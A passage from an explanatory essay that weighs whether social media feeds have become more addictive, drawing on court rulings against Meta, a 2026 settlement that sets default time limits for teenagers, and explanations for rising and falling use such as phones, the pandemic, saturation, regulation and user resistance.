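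The companies have also won some arguments. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026). Three months earlier, a different court had let thousands of other suits proceed, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). These rulings concern who may sue and for what, not how addictive any feed is. A New Mexico jury's order that Meta pay $375 million, sometimes mentioned alongside the Los Angeles verdict, came in a case largely about sexual predators and children's safety.

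None of the findings in these cases were about whether feeds had become more addictive over time. Kaley's lawyers had to prove that the design was dangerous while she was using it, not that Instagram was harder to leave in 2022 than in 2015. A jury could have found against Meta even if Instagram had become easier to leave.

### Why use might rise or fall

Phones probably explain a large part of the long rise in use. In 2012 many people could reach Facebook only from a computer, but by 2021 most had it on their phones. Average use worldwide could have grown a great deal even if ranking had not improved.

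The pandemic then kept people at home. The Financial Times column argues that the later decline in use is not just a pandemic increase wearing off, since use rose and fell smoothly over more than a decade. That is evidence against a sudden jump and drop, but habits formed in lockdown could take years to fade, which would also look smooth.

Saturation explains well why growth in use would stop, but not why use would fall. The Post's heavy users already spent a quarter of their waking day on TikTok, and any further use has to compete with work and sleep. The column attributes the fall to worse content, as apps fill up with provocation and generated clips. This would fit Facebook's long tests, in which features that raised use at first eventually drove people away. But it doesn't easily explain North America, where, according to the column, the content is just as poor and people keep watching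 more of it.

Regulation came too late to have caused the turn in 2022. The EU's rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the first findings against TikTok's design came in 2026. Regulation will have more effect on usage from now on. Meta settled with American states in August 2026, and NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. The limit drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms. If American teenagers spend less time on Instagram in 2027, that will therefore be poor evidence that its ranking has weakened.

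Attitudes have changed as well. A 2025 Deloitte survey, quoted by Human Progress, found that nearly a quarter of British consumers, and nearly a third of Generation Z, had deleted a social media app in the previous year. Ofcom, in its 2026 research on adults' media habits, describes people as more cautious about social media. In the student survey described earlier, though, most of those who had uninstalled an app later went back to it. The age pattern in Deloitte's survey still matches GWI's, in which young people cut their time the most.

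If resistance has grown, flat or falling use doesn't refute the claim that feeds have a stronger pull. Suppose everyone watches for 100 minutes a day, and better ranking then raises this to 120 for anyone who doesn't limit their use. If a quarter of users set limits that hold them to 40 minutes, the average is still 100, even though the other three quarters watch more than before.

This defence of the drift argument needs independent support, because otherwise it could explain away any figures, by attributing a rise in use to a stronger feed and a fall to more resistance. If the example is right, the gap in use between heavy and light users should widen, which researchers could check. Ofcom and the platforms could look for this in measured data by publishing how time is spread among users as well as the average. For British children such a record has barely begun, because Ofcom first measured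 a nationally representative sample in 2025, according to its *Children's Passive Online Measurement report 2*. One useful starting point from that year's figures is that children aged 8 to 14 did between 4% and 10% of their viewing and messaging on YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok and WhatsApp between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., depending on the app.
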